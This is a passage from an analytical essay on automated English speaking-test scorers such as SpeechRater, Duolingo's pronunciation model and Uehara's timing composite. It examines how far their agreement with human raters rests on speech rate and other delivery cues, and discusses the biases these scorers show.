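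ETS researchers have tried checking the position of stress directly. Zechner, Xi and Chen (2011), in *Evaluating prosodic features for automated scoring of non-native read speech*, compared 741 recordings of learners reading aloud with a native speaker's reading of the same texts. Measures of how closely stress and tone positions matched correlated at up to 0.54 with human proficiency scores. For measures based on rhythm and on how often each kind of stress or tone occurred, the strongest correlation was only −0.38 (higher values went with lower scores).

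So checking where stress falls seems to work better, at least for reading aloud. An open-ended answer has no native recording of the same words to compare with. A program could look up each word's stress in a dictionary that allowed for different varieties of English, but the dictionary would not show which words in the sentence the speaker should emphasise.

### How much of rhythm is just speed?

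In *Applying Rhythm Metrics to Non-native Spontaneous Speech*, Lai, Evanini and Zechner tested rhythm measures on 1,019 TOEFL practice test answers from 239 people, who had 50 different first languages among them. Two raters scored each answer from 1 to 4.

One of the best predictors was the raw pairwise variability index, which is the average difference in length between neighbouring syllables. If three syllables last 200, 300 and 150 milliseconds, the differences are 100 and 150, and the index is 125. A person who said the same syllables at half the speed would get 250, although the rhythm would be the same.

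The normalised version corrects for this by dividing each difference by the average length of the two syllables. The example then gives 100 ÷ 250 = 0.40 and 150 ÷ 225 = 0.67, which average about 0.53 at either speed. (Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.)

The raw index for syllables had correlations of −0.44 and −0.36 with the two raters' scores, about as strong as those for speech rate (0.41 and 0.40). Normalising the index weakened the correlations to −0.22 and −0.16, and the normalised index for vowels alone did not correlate significantly with either rater's scores. Much of the information in the raw index was apparently about speed. Lai and colleagues also concluded that speaking rate dominated, but recommended adding rhythm measures to automated scorers.

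Their results also fit poorly with the traditional theory that English is "stress-timed", with roughly equal intervals between stresses, while languages such as Spanish are "syllable-timed", with syllables of roughly equal length. If that were right, neighbouring vowels should differ more in length in native English, but in this study they differed less in native speakers' speech than in learners'. If the theory does not describe how native speakers talk in a test, it is a poor basis for grading learners.

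A newer method separates rhythm from speed better. *Self-supervised Speech Comparison for L2 Phone, Rhythm, and Intonation Scoring* (2026) aligns a learner's recording with a native speaker's recording of the same sentence and tracks their relative pace from moment to moment. A learner who takes 20% longer throughout gets an irregularity score of zero because the relative pace is constant, while one who rushes some words and drags out others gets a higher score. This is a fairer measure of rhythm, but it still uses one native speaker's performance as the standard.

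### Duolingo's attempt to score intelligibility

Cai and colleagues tried to avoid that standard by training a neural network on a different kind of rating. They took 2,624 excerpts of about 30 seconds each from 1,312 people's real Duolingo English Test answers. The test takers included native English speakers from several regions, such as Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia, and speakers of 29 other first languages.

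Expert raters gave each excerpt one mark from 1 to 6 for pronunciation. They used descriptions from the Common European Framework that cover overall control, individual sounds and prosody (stress, rhythm and intonation), with an emphasis on whether the speaker can be understood.

The program first transcribes the answer using Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which tends to leave out hesitations and repetitions. It then converts the transcript into the expected sounds and compares them with the recording. The expected sounds are based on patterns in many people's speech, so speakers are not measured against a single ideal accent. The network scores the answer by combining these comparisons across words and longer stretches of speech.

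To compare scorers, the researchers used a rank correlation, which considers only the order in which the scores put the answers.

| Scorer | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Second human rater | 0.86 |
| Duolingo's new scorer | 0.82 |
| Microsoft's prosody score | 0.77 |
| Microsoft's overall pronunciation score | 0.75 |
| Whisper's confidence in its transcript | 0.72 |
| Duolingo's network trained on a different dataset | 0.71 |
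| Goodness of pronunciation, a standard measure of individual sounds | 0.66 |

The new scorer came close to human agreement, but its training ratings used the same rubric as the test ratings, which gave it an advantage over the others. The alternative dataset also differed in its recordings, which were of Mandarin speakers reading short sentences aloud, so the gap between 0.71 and 0.82 does not measure how much the focus on intelligibility helped.

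The researchers also didn't measure intelligibility in the strict sense, since no listeners wrote down what the speakers said to check how much they had understood. Expert impressions are an imperfect substitute. *The relationship between intelligibility and comprehensibility in second language speech* (Crowther, Isbell and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which actual understanding and rated ease of understanding correlated at about 0.60 for learners of Arabic and Spanish, but only 0.28 for learners of English.

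Cai and colleagues also checked whether people with the same human rating got different machine scores. They found no evidence of bias by gender, but every scorer they tested gave Windows users lower scores than Mac users with the same human ratings. The gap was largest for Duolingo's new scorer. Windows recordings had slightly more background noise on average, and Windows users in the training data had lower pronunciation ratings. The researchers think the network had learned to associate poor audio with poor pronunciation.

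The scorer was also biased against speakers of languages from two families. The researchers suggest a similar cause and note that speakers of Indo-Aryan languages, such as Hindi and Bengali, had below-average ratings in the training data. The check assumes the human ratings are correct, so it would miss any bias that the raters and the scorer shared.

The researchers wrote that these problems needed fixing before the scorer could be used in the real test. Duolingo has since said on its blog that it balanced the training data across devices and language backgrounds, added simulated recording conditions and more accented speech, and now uses an extended version of the scorer. The post includes no figures for how much bias remains.

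## Why does agreement with human examiners not settle the question?

Test providers usually defend an automated score by showing how closely it agrees with human scores. But a program that measures only speed can agree with examiners as closely as one that measures grammar and vocabulary.

### Two scorers with equal agreement

Suppose that examiners' scores correlate at 0.8 with speaking ability, and that two programs' scores each correlate at 0.75 with it. One program measures how well people use the language, and the other measures only how fast they talk. Suppose also that each program's errors are independent of the examiners' errors.

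If two programs' scores each correlate at 0.75 with ability, examiners' scores correlate with it at 0.8, and the scores have only ability in common, then each program correlates with the examiners at 0.60 (0.75 × 0.8). The programs correlate with each other at only 0.56 (0.75 × 0.75), so they would often disagree about individuals even though they agree equally well with the examiners.

Suppose a coaching school teaches people to talk faster, which raises their speed by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average) but leaves their ability unchanged. Someone who started with an average speed score would move ahead of about 84% of uncoached test takers, while the other program and the examiners would give the same marks as before.

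| | Language-use scorer | Speed scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with ability | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Correlation with examiners | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Effect of coaching on a person's score | None | +1 standard deviation |
| Correlation with examiners if a random half take the coaching | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Correlation with examiners if everyone takes it | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A rise in scores from coaching would be hard to notice from the agreement figures. If everyone takes the coaching and every automated score rises by the same amount, the correlation with human examiners' scores does not change.

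Graders whose scores correlate similarly with human scores can also differ in harshness. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The models' correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the average marks of the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. A provider can find and correct this difference in harshness by comparing averages, but two scorers that measure different things may have the same average as well as the same correlation with human scores.

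### A score based almost entirely on timing

*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) provides a real example. Uehara works for Aflo Technologies, the company behind the scoring system in the paper.

Uehara used 130 recordings of learners from the ICNALE Global Rating Archives, a collection of English speech and writing, mostly by university students in Asia. Each recording is the first 90 seconds of a role play in which a student tries to persuade a supervisor to let them keep a part-time job. About 80 people rated every recording on ten criteria.

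Uehara's composite score averages five measures: speech rate, mean length of run, pause ratio, the frequency of long pauses, and the speech recogniser's confidence in the words it transcribed, a rough proxy for intelligibility. Uehara put the measures on a common scale and decided in advance whether each should raise or lower the score, without fitting any weights to the human ratings. The composite does not directly measure grammar, vocabulary or ideas. It also leaves out articulation rate, which has the best support of any timing measure as a sign of language knowledge but had almost no correlation with rated fluency in these recordings (0.08).

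The composite's rank correlation with the average fluency rating was 0.764. This is partly circular because the fluency criterion included how much people said and whether fillers and similar features stood out, according to Ishikawa (2023) in *Assessment of L2 English Learner Utterances in Persuasion Roleplays*. More surprisingly, the composite predicted ratings of the speakers' ideas nearly as well.

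The table shows the nine criteria for which Uehara gives separate figures. The descriptions follow the rating guide in *The ICNALE Global Rating Archives* (Ishikawa, 2024). The correlation for the tenth criterion, willingness to communicate, was in the same range.

| Criterion | What raters judged | Correlation with composite | Same, controlling for overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | How fluent the speaker is | 0.76 | +0.44 |
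| Accuracy | Freedom from errors in vocabulary and grammar | 0.74 | +0.27 |
| Involvement | Efforts to draw the listener in | 0.74 | +0.22 |
| Intelligibility | How well the rater could make out the language | 0.74 | +0.22 |
| Complexity | Use of complex words and grammar | 0.71 | −0.04 |
| Comprehensibility | How well the rater understood the content | 0.71 | −0.07 |
| Logicality | Whether the ideas are logical and reasonable | 0.69 | −0.17 |
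| Purposefulness | Attention to the purpose of the task | 0.68 | −0.21 |
| Sophistication | Originality and critical thought | 0.68 | −0.30 |

Uehara also measured how closely individual raters agreed with the consensus on fluency. The correlations had a mean of 0.62 and a median of 0.73, so the composite's ranking of the speakers was closer to the consensus than a typical rater's. Pairs of raters correlated at only 0.39 on average.

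However, these raters were not a panel of professional examiners. Ishikawa reports that 39 of the 80 taught English and that 12 had never rated student speech before. They trained by reading a guide and passing an online test. Two TOEFL raters agree much more closely (0.96), so they would be harder to outdo with a timing formula.

### Telling a language model where the pauses are

Uehara then asked DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to rate fluency from the transcripts. One prompt included summary statistics about the pauses, such as their number and average length. Another marked each pause where it occurred in the transcript. A third did the same and told the model to give more weight to pauses in the middle of a clause, especially before uncommon words.

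The second and third prompts gave the model more relevant information, since pauses within clauses are the more informative kind, but they did not improve agreement. The correlations with rated fluency were 0.77 for the summary statistics, 0.71 for the marked pauses and 0.69 for the marked pauses with instructions. These differences were within the margin of error, and with 130 speakers the experiment could have missed a difference of up to about 0.1 or 0.15.

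One possible reason is that the model is bad at using pause locations. Another is that speakers who pause often within clauses also pause a lot overall, so the summary gives most of the same information about how speakers rank. In that case, agreement with raters could not distinguish a scorer that uses pause locations from one that only counts pauses. All three prompts included pauses in some form, so the comparison does not show how much the model relied on pauses.

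Averaging the composite with DeepSeek's rating raised the correlation to 0.818, higher than that of 81% of the raters. Most of the gain came from breaking ties, because DeepSeek used only about six different scores and the composite put speakers with the same score in a better order.

### Is the composite specific to delivery?

Uehara argues that the composite measures delivery and not general proficiency. The main evidence is the partial correlations in the last column of the table. These estimate how the composite relates to each criterion among speakers with the same holistic score, the single overall mark that raters gave each recording. The partial correlation is +0.44 for fluency and −0.30 for sophistication, which Uehara takes to mean that the composite "actively diverges from content".

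But negative values are nearly unavoidable here. Suppose two speakers have the same overall score, and this score is close to the average of the ten criteria. If one has a higher mark for fluency, the other must have a higher mark for something else. A measure that correlates positively with fluency will then tend to correlate negatively with some of the other criteria, even if good ideas do not themselves lower it.

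Clemans (1966) proved an exact version of this in *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures*. If researchers subtract each person's average from that person's scores, the adjusted scores add up to zero for every person. Their covariances with any outside measure (covariance is correlation before rescaling) must then add up to zero too, so unless they are all zero, some are negative.

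Uehara controlled for a separate holistic score, not the average of the ten criteria, so the sum does not have to be exactly zero. In this archive, however, the two are almost identical. Ishikawa analysed 65 raters' marks for the same speeches and a few others, and found that a single underlying dimension accounted for 97.75% of the variance in the ten averaged criteria. Each criterion correlated with it at 0.98 or higher. Uehara's nine partial correlations average just 0.04, as expected from the arithmetic.

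With so little variance left over, small differences also become large ones. The formula for the partial correlation between the composite (C) and a criterion (K), controlling for the holistic score (H), is:

(r_CK − r_CH × r_KH) ÷ √((1 − r_CH²)(1 − r_KH²))

Suppose that the composite correlates at 0.72 with the holistic score, and that fluency and sophistication both correlate at 0.98 with it. The denominator of the partial correlation is then about 0.138, which multiplies the numerator by about seven. Fluency's original correlation of 0.764 becomes +0.42, and sophistication's 0.682 becomes −0.17. If sophistication correlated at 0.99 with the holistic score, its partial correlation would be −0.31. The 0.72 is only an assumption, but the example shows that values like Uehara's can come from criteria that are almost indistinguishable.

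*Difficulties in the statistical control of halo*, a 1982 article about ratings of job performance, objects more generally to this kind of adjustment, arguing that controlling for an overall rating also removes real differences in performance. Someone who communicates well probably deserves high marks on several criteria, and the adjustment removes that real similarity between the marks along with any rater error.

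The order of the criteria is still informative. The composite was more closely related to fluency than to sophistication both before and after the adjustment, and Ishikawa found that the small remaining differences between criteria separated most of the language criteria from logicality and purposefulness. But the best reason to call the composite a measure of delivery is that it consists of timing measures and recogniser confidence. The partial correlations add little to that evidence, and they do not change the finding that the composite predicted ratings of content.

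### What goes into a human score

Fluent speakers may really have had better ideas, or at least have expressed more of them in 90 seconds. Language skills tend to develop together. The other explanation is a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a speaker influences the marks they give on specific criteria.

The rating procedure could easily have produced halo effects. Raters gave each speech a holistic score before rating it on the ten criteria. They also had little evidence for judging qualities such as originality, since the median learner spoke only 84 words. The guide distinguished intelligibility of the language from comprehensibility of the content, but Ishikawa found that raters seemed to treat both as matters of language.

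Delivery cannot be the only source of the overlap, because the archive's essays show the same pattern. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) averaged the marks that the 12 most consistent of 80 raters gave to 140 essays. Holistic scores correlated at 0.976 to 0.993 with scores for complexity, logicality and willingness to communicate, the three criteria they compared.

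GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, then graded the essays. Its ratings of complexity correlated at 0.848 with the human marks for complexity, but the scores it gave when asked only for an overall score correlated with those marks at 0.927. The difference was much bigger for willingness to communicate, where the specific ratings correlated at 0.340 with the human marks and the overall scores at 0.910. Both criteria were matched better by scores produced without their definitions, so a high correlation with marks for, say, vocabulary is weak evidence that a program has measured vocabulary.

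For *Investigating the Combined Effects of Rater Expertise, Working Memory Capacity*, Han had 90 raters score recordings from the British Council's Aptis test. More experienced raters were only slightly more accurate. Six raters also described their thoughts while scoring. They most often mentioned applying the rubric, evaluating the answer and recalling what the speaker had said. The experts referred to the rubric considerably more than the novices.

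Such reports are useful, but people may not know everything that affects their judgement. In *Reactions to second language speech*, ratings of accent, fluency and ease of understanding correlated strongly with a measure of prosody. Bosker's altered recordings showed that timing alone can change ratings of fluency. In *Testing the malleability of teachers’ judgments of second language speech*, a prompt intended to create a negative bias led native-speaking teachers to give lower marks for accent, ease of understanding and the accuracy of vowels and consonants. Non-native teachers responded with more favourable marks.

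Having many raters solves only part of this problem. Uehara estimates that one rater's fluency scores have a reliability of 0.37, where 1 would mean no random error, while the average of about 80 raters has a reliability of 0.98. Averaging works because individual raters' quirks cancel out, but if most raters are a little too impressed by smooth speech, smooth speakers' average scores will still be a little too high.

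A shared habit like that can even make the wrong scorer look better. In the worked example, suppose examiners sometimes overrate fast talkers, so their errors correlate at 0.3 with the speed scorer's. The speed scorer's correlation with examiners then rises from 0.60 to 0.72, while the language-use scorer's stays at 0.60.

### How a model can exaggerate what raters do

A scorer trained on marks from raters who favour smooth speech will probably give it higher marks too. But a scorer can also learn to rely on speed when the raters ignore it.

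In the original example, examiners' errors have nothing to do with speed. If a developer combines the language-use and speed measures using the weights that best predict examiners' scores, the two get equal weights because they predict ability equally well. The correlation with examiners rises from 0.60 to 0.68, but talking one standard deviation faster now raises a person's score by more than half a standard deviation. With the language-use measure alone, talking faster would have had no effect.

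But language use is harder to measure than speed. If the language-use measure's correlation with ability were 0.5 instead of 0.75, the best prediction would give speed about two and a half times as much weight as language use, and the examiners would not have caused this. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026) considers models that rely on a cue more than human raters do.

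Models could also reproduce other patterns in human scores. In *Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?*, Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2023) examined human scores and scores from BERT, an early language model, for people with similar proficiency in English, and found moderate bias related to first language.

The evidence on halo effects is less worrying. Sunkavalli at first found somewhat stronger halo effects in language models than in trained raters, but the models and raters had marked different essays on different criteria. When both marked the same essays on the same criteria, there was no credible evidence that the models' halo effects were stronger. Asking a model to mark each criterion in a separate request roughly halved the effect.

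### What agreement is good for

Test providers can fairly reply that examiners are the accepted standard, since universities and governments already rely on their judgement and nobody can measure ability directly. Examiners can also notice an irrelevant answer or a serious grammatical error, so their scores reflect language use even if delivery affects them too. If a program disagreed with examiners most of the time, its provider would need a very good explanation.

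The TOEFL engine's high agreement with human ratings also suggests that it uses more than simple timing. Its correlation of 0.89 corresponds to about 79% of the variance. Uehara's composite accounted for about 58% of the variance in rankings for fluency (0.764 squared), and the best single timing measures in Ginther and colleagues' Purdue study accounted for about 52% of the variance in scores. The comparison is rough because the samples and tasks differ, and it does not show how much of the engine's score still depends on timing.

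Agreement is also most reassuring for people who resemble those in the sample and speak as they did. Among them, speed and language ability usually go together, so a program can rely on either one and get most scores about right. People who speak slowly but accurately, or quickly but badly, would reveal which one it relies on, but a large sample may include too few of them to affect the correlation much.

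## How much do scorers built on measured features depend on delivery?

A feature-based scorer's formula is hard to interpret in practice, because people who speak smoothly also tend to know more words and make fewer mistakes. This is true even though its designers can look up how much a pause or a rare word counts, which should make it the easiest kind of scorer to check.

### What the providers publish

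According to *A three-stage approach to the automated scoring of spontaneous spoken responses*, ETS's SpeechRater worked in three stages in its early years. First, a filter set aside recordings the program could not score. A second model then predicted the human score for each remaining answer from features of fluency, pronunciation, vocabulary diversity and grammar. A third combined several answers into a total with a margin of error. ETS considered the program's accuracy and coverage of the construct good enough for low-stakes practice. *Automated Scoring of Spontaneous Speech Using SpeechRater v1.0* (Xi, Higgins and colleagues, 2008) judged that version by its agreement with human raters and by how well it fit the construct and the intended use of the scores.

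*Automated Scoring of Nonnative Speech Using the SpeechRater v. 5.0 Engine* (Chen, Zechner and colleagues, 2018) describes the version of SpeechRater that ETS introduced in 2016. By then ETS had also developed features for content and discourse. The score still came from linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results. Loukina and Yoon explain that the designers of such a model must decide which features to include and how much weight to give each.

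The public cannot see all of those decisions for the current engine. ETS tells customers that SpeechRater evaluates pronunciation, fluency, vocabulary and grammar, and the TOEFL manual gives examples of features. My Speaking Score, a company that licenses the program, notes in *Scoring TOEFL® Speaking responses* that the details of the calculations are undisclosed.

Cambridge's 2020 account of Linguaskill, Pearson's scoring guides and the Duolingo researchers' paper on pronunciation do not give figures for how much of a speaking grade comes from delivery. The most detailed evidence about feature weights comes from research models, which may differ from the programs that grade real tests.

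### Choosing the features

*Automated Scoring of Speaking Items in an Assessment for Teachers of English* (Zechner, Evanini and colleagues, 2014) describes how ETS researchers selected features for one test. Their program could compute more than 100 features, and they kept about 10 for each type of question. They wanted features that correlated with human scores, measured something experts considered relevant, together covered every part of the construct, and overlapped little.

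Zechner and colleagues' final list has 20 features, of which eight measure fluency, three prosody and one pronunciation. Two of the fluency features use silences within clauses, so the ETS researchers had at least tried measuring the more informative kind of pause. The only vocabulary feature is the number of different words divided by the duration of the answer, so someone who says the same words faster gets a higher value. The researchers acknowledge this by labelling it a measure of both vocabulary and fluency.

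In this test, content features correlated with human scores at up to 0.67, and fluency features at no more than 0.33. Test takers mostly read aloud, repeated sentences or built sentences from words they were given, so the expected answers were largely known in advance. Content is much harder to check in an open-ended answer.

### A model with three-quarters of its weight on delivery

In *Feature selection for automated speech scoring* (2015), Loukina, Zechner and colleagues published the weights of two models that score more open-ended speech. They trained the models on 9,956 answers and tested them on 47,642 answers from other people. The human raters considered intelligibility, grammar, vocabulary and how well each person developed the topic.

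For the first model, an expert in English language learning chose 12 features by hand. For the second, the researchers started with 75 features and used a method called the lasso to choose among them. The lasso looks for the weights that minimise

(sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of the absolute weights).

Each unit of weight adds to the total, so a feature keeps its weight only if it improves the predictions enough. A larger λ sets more weights to zero. The researchers chose a λ that left 25 features, and they did not allow negative weights.

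The table shows each group's share of the total weight, after putting the features on a common scale.

| What the features measure | Expert's 12 features | Lasso's 25 features |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 58.0% | 52.7% |
| Pronunciation accuracy | 9.8% | 15.1% |
| Prosody | 8.0% | 3.5% |
| **All delivery** | **75.9%** | **71.2%** |
| Grammar | 15.5% | 10.3% |
| Vocabulary | 8.6% | 18.3% |
| **All language use** | **24.1%** | **28.6%** |

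Both models gave more than half their weight to fluency and had no features for topic development, although the human raters considered it. Yet the lasso model's scores for single answers correlated at 0.65 with a human rater's, slightly above the 0.62 between two raters. For each person's total score across answers, the model's correlation with human scores was 0.84, compared with about 0.9 expected between two raters.

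### Why a weight can have the wrong sign

Loukina and colleagues reversed the scale of features that indicate worse speech, such as the number of hesitations, so that a higher value should always mean better speech. But when they allowed negative weights, 38% to 45% of the weights were negative on average, depending on the method.

Negative weights are a validity problem even if the model predicts scores well. If vocabulary had a negative weight, for example, and two people were equal on every other feature, the one with the better vocabulary would get the lower score. A test provider would struggle to justify that to a test taker. Requiring positive weights reduced the correlation with human scores only slightly, from 0.67 to about 0.65.

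The wrong signs partly result from features that overlap. Suppose a model uses only speech rate and "few pauses" (the pause ratio with its scale reversed), which correlate at 0.9. If speech rate correlates with human scores at r₁ and few pauses at r₂, ordinary regression gives speech rate a weight of

(r₁ − 0.9 × r₂) ÷ (1 − 0.9²).

The weight for few pauses is the same with r₁ and r₂ swapped. Small differences between samples then lead to very different weights.

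| | r₁ (speech rate) | r₂ (few pauses) | Weight on speech rate | Weight on few pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Sample 2 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| Sample 3 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.72 | −0.08 |

The first and third formulas would produce scores that correlate at 0.96 for the people in sample 1, even though the first seems to give equal weight to speed and pauses and the third seems to reward pausing slightly.

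Pausing can also have a sizable effect on the score when pauses have a low weight, because silence lowers speech rate. Suppose someone says 45 syllables in 20 seconds, including 5 seconds of silence. If this person cuts the silence to 2 seconds and articulates at the same speed, the answer takes 17 seconds, and speech rate rises from 2.25 to 2.65 syllables per second. The score would rise even under a formula that used only speech rate.

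A weight with the wrong sign can contain useful information. Of two people with the same speech rate, the one who pauses more must articulate faster. A negative weight on having few pauses favors that person, so it may indirectly reward articulation rate, the best-supported timing measure. Measuring articulation rate directly would be clearer, and Loukina and colleagues similarly suggest that new combined features might recover what their models lost by excluding negative weights.

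### What happens without the delivery features?

Another approach, called ablation, is to leave out a whole group of features, retrain the model and see how much worse it gets. Loukina, Madnani and Cahill (2017), in *Speech- and Text-driven Features for Automated Scoring of English Speaking Tasks*, trained separate models for 147 questions, using 153,461 answers from 33,503 people. The text features were the words, letter sequences and grammatical relations in the automatic transcript. The speech features covered speaking rate, pauses, sound quality, stress and the length of individual sounds.

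The table shows how much of the variance in human scores each model predicted for new test takers. General questions asked test takers for opinions or preferences, while source-based questions asked about material they had just read or heard.

| Features in the model | General questions | Source-based questions |
|---|---|---|
| Text and speech | 0.352 | 0.442 |
| Text only | 0.335 | 0.431 |
| Speech only | 0.325 | 0.394 |
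| Speaking rate only | 0.275 | 0.341 |

Removing every speech feature lowered the model's result by only 0.017 on general questions and 0.011 on source-based ones. The speech features alone did nearly as well as the full model, and speaking rate alone achieved more than three-quarters of the full model's result. The speech features and the other features can largely replace each other because they contain much of the same information about who will score well. The small drop therefore need not contradict the 2015 models, which put over 70% of their weight on delivery.

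The text-only model also had some information about delivery, because its features included the approximate length of the transcript, which partly reflects speaking speed when answers are timed. The result shows that a scorer can do without direct measurements of delivery, but it may still need information about speed.

On general questions, delivery would get credit for 92% of the full model's performance if the researchers added it first (0.325 ÷ 0.352), but only 5% if they added it last (0.017 ÷ 0.352). Shapley values, a method from game theory, average a feature group's contribution over every possible order, which gives delivery (0.325 + 0.017) ÷ 2 = 0.171 and text 0.181. This is a reasonable way to divide the credit, but the nearly equal split doesn't show that either group alone could achieve most of the full model's performance.

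Researchers also use Shapley values to explain individual scores, but the credit each feature gets can depend on how the method fills in missing values. For example, a formula might use only speech rate to score someone who speaks one standard deviation faster than average and pauses one standard deviation less. If the method replaces missing values with those of random test takers, pauses get no credit. If it estimates missing values from the person's other features, few pauses predict fast speech. With the same correlation of 0.9, pauses then get 45% of the credit for the score, even though the formula doesn't use them.

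### Did one model learn its rubric?

Bamdev and colleagues, whose 2021 scorer used ETS's stress features, applied several of these methods to one model. Their data came from an English speaking test for job applicants, mostly in the Philippines. Applicants answered six prompts, each of which had 7,432 to 8,042 usable answers. Two experts graded every answer for delivery, language use and topic development, and a third settled disagreements.

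The researchers compared several kinds of model and chose XGBoost, which adds the predictions of many small decision trees. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The model averaged 0.475 across the six prompts, while two human raters averaged about 0.73.

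The researchers added groups of features one at a time, then removed each group from the full model. Their content features recorded which words people used, giving more weight to less common ones.

| Prompt | Kappa, content only | Content and fluency | All features | Loss without fluency | Loss without grammar and vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 2.5% | 9.4% |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 2.7% | 10.7% |
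| 3 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 3.8% | 10.9% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 5.6% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 2.6% | 7.3% |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 3.4% | 13.1% |

Adding fluency more than doubled agreement on three of the prompts, but removing it from the full model made little difference. Grammar and vocabulary seem more important than fluency by the removal test. However, many grammar and vocabulary features are simple counts, such as of words, verbs or adverbs in the answer, which also depend on speaking speed.

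These totals were also among the group's best predictors. The number of adverbs correlated with human scores at 0.40 and the number of words at 0.38. Features that depend less on the amount of speech had much weaker correlations, including average sentence length (0.07) and average word complexity (0.03). The main exception was the number of different words in 50-word samples, which correlated at 0.31 to 0.37 and is better evidence that vocabulary itself mattered.

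The researchers drew partial dependence plots for prompt 4 to see how the model used individual features. For speaking rate, they set every answer to the same rate, such as 1.5 words per second, left its other features unchanged, averaged the model's predictions, and repeated this for other rates. The predicted score rose steeply between about 1.35 and 2.4 words per second and then levelled off. It fell as "um" and similar sounds became more frequent. These curves look sensible, but the method can combine features in ways no real speaker could, such as pairing 2.4 words per second with the long pauses of a much slower answer.

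Shapley values for the same prompt linked higher scores to faster speech, more adverbs, more varied words and a higher percentage of consonants. Frequent silences and a high percentage of stressed syllables lowered the score.

Bamdev and colleagues' conclusion that the model had learned the rubric is much stronger than their evidence supports. Graders did consider pace and hesitation, and the model generally used them in the right direction, but a model that used speed as a shortcut would produce similar plots. The rubric also does not mention the percentage of consonants, which may be higher in fluent speech because hesitant speakers draw out their vowels. The percentage of stressed syllables had practically no correlation with human scores (0.04), so it is hard to see why a high value should lower a grade.

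The model had no direct measure of some things in the rubric, including grammatical accuracy, coherence and the pronunciation of individual sounds. The researchers planned to add these in a later version. Without them, the model could learn to reward coherent answers only through other features that tend to accompany coherence.

### Explainable scorers from 2025

A simpler model can make such problems easier to find. In *Towards explainable automatic spoken language assessment*, Marchal, Stuiver and colleagues built a linear model with 21 features based on the marking criteria for the Dutch integration exams. They tested it on recordings from Speak & Improve, a website for English learners. Its overall scores correlated at 0.77 with human scores, and 83% were within half a point of them on a six-point scale. A more complex baseline model achieved 0.75 and 73%.

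The strongest predictor was the speech recogniser's confidence in its transcript. The number of different grammatical relations and the number of different words came next, ahead of any measure of speed or pauses. This model therefore appears to depend less on fluency than ETS's 2015 research models did. But both language features are again totals, so they also increase when someone says more.

The model's weights also had an obvious fault, because they gave higher scores to people who made more grammatical errors. Marchal and colleagues suggest that the error count may have added no information once the model included the fluency measures. Another possible reason is that the feature counts errors per answer instead of per word, so people who say more have more chances to make mistakes. The software that counted errors was also unreliable, and found no error in "I am interested to improve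 my English speaking".

The effect was positive only in the version that included human annotations of hesitations, disfluencies and pronunciation errors. The fully automatic version did almost as well, with a correlation of 0.76. Recogniser confidence was a flawed measure of pronunciation because it was sometimes high for heavily accented speech that human raters marked down, and low for intelligible speech with background noise.

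In *Beyond accuracy*, Mawalim, Leong and colleagues studied 446 video interviews with students aged 9 to 16 who were applying to schools and universities. Two experts rated each student's vocabulary, grammar, fluency, interaction and coherence. The researchers trained models to predict whether a student's overall score was at least 4 out of 6, as it was for 60% of the students.

| Information given to the model | Correct predictions |
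|---|---|
| Pitch, loudness and timing of speech | 82.1% |
| Number and length of speaking turns | 81.8% |
| Transcript, processed by a language model | 79.5% |
| Facial movements | 65.1% |
| Speech, turns and facial movements together | 83.2% |

The best combination in the table did not use the students' words. Pitch, loudness and timing were better than the transcript at predicting ratings of how well students planned what they said (77% compared with 68%). For verb tenses, the transcript was only slightly better (74% compared with 71%).

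The words may still contain as much information about ability. The transcript model had 1,024 numbers to work with and only 446 interviews to learn from, so it may have missed a lot. The experts' ratings of coherence also correlated at more than 0.9 with the overall score, so a model could predict them without measuring coherence.

The turn-taking model's success is partly reasonable, because the rubric covers participation and students with better English can usually give longer answers. But Mawalim and colleagues' six statistics about speaking turns cannot distinguish a detailed answer from a rambling one, although the rubric has separate criteria for detail and rambling.

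## What do scorers trained on raw audio or transcripts rely on?

An end-to-end scorer has no list of weighted features that researchers can look up, so they have to infer what it relies on from its scores or the numbers inside the network. Both kinds of evidence are easy to misread.

### How a network can learn length and speed

Transcript-based networks such as BERT don't need a separate word count to measure the length of an answer. They process a transcript as a sequence of words and word fragments and encode the position of each one, so the position of the last word reveals the length. When answers are timed, it also gives a good indication of speech rate.

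Many audio-based scorers start from wav2vec 2.0, a network that Meta trained on large amounts of speech. It produces a set of numbers for every 20 milliseconds of sound, so a 20-second answer gives about 1,000 sets. Some scorers average these sets before predicting a score. If one of the numbers is 1 during silence and 0 during speech, its average is the pause ratio, which would be 0.25 for a 20-second answer with five seconds of silence.

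wav2vec 2.0 does seem to contain this kind of information. *What all do audio transformer models hear?* (2021) tested whether a simple model could work out measures of fluency, such as speaking rate and pauses, from the network's internal numbers. For non-native speech, the information was mostly in the middle layers.

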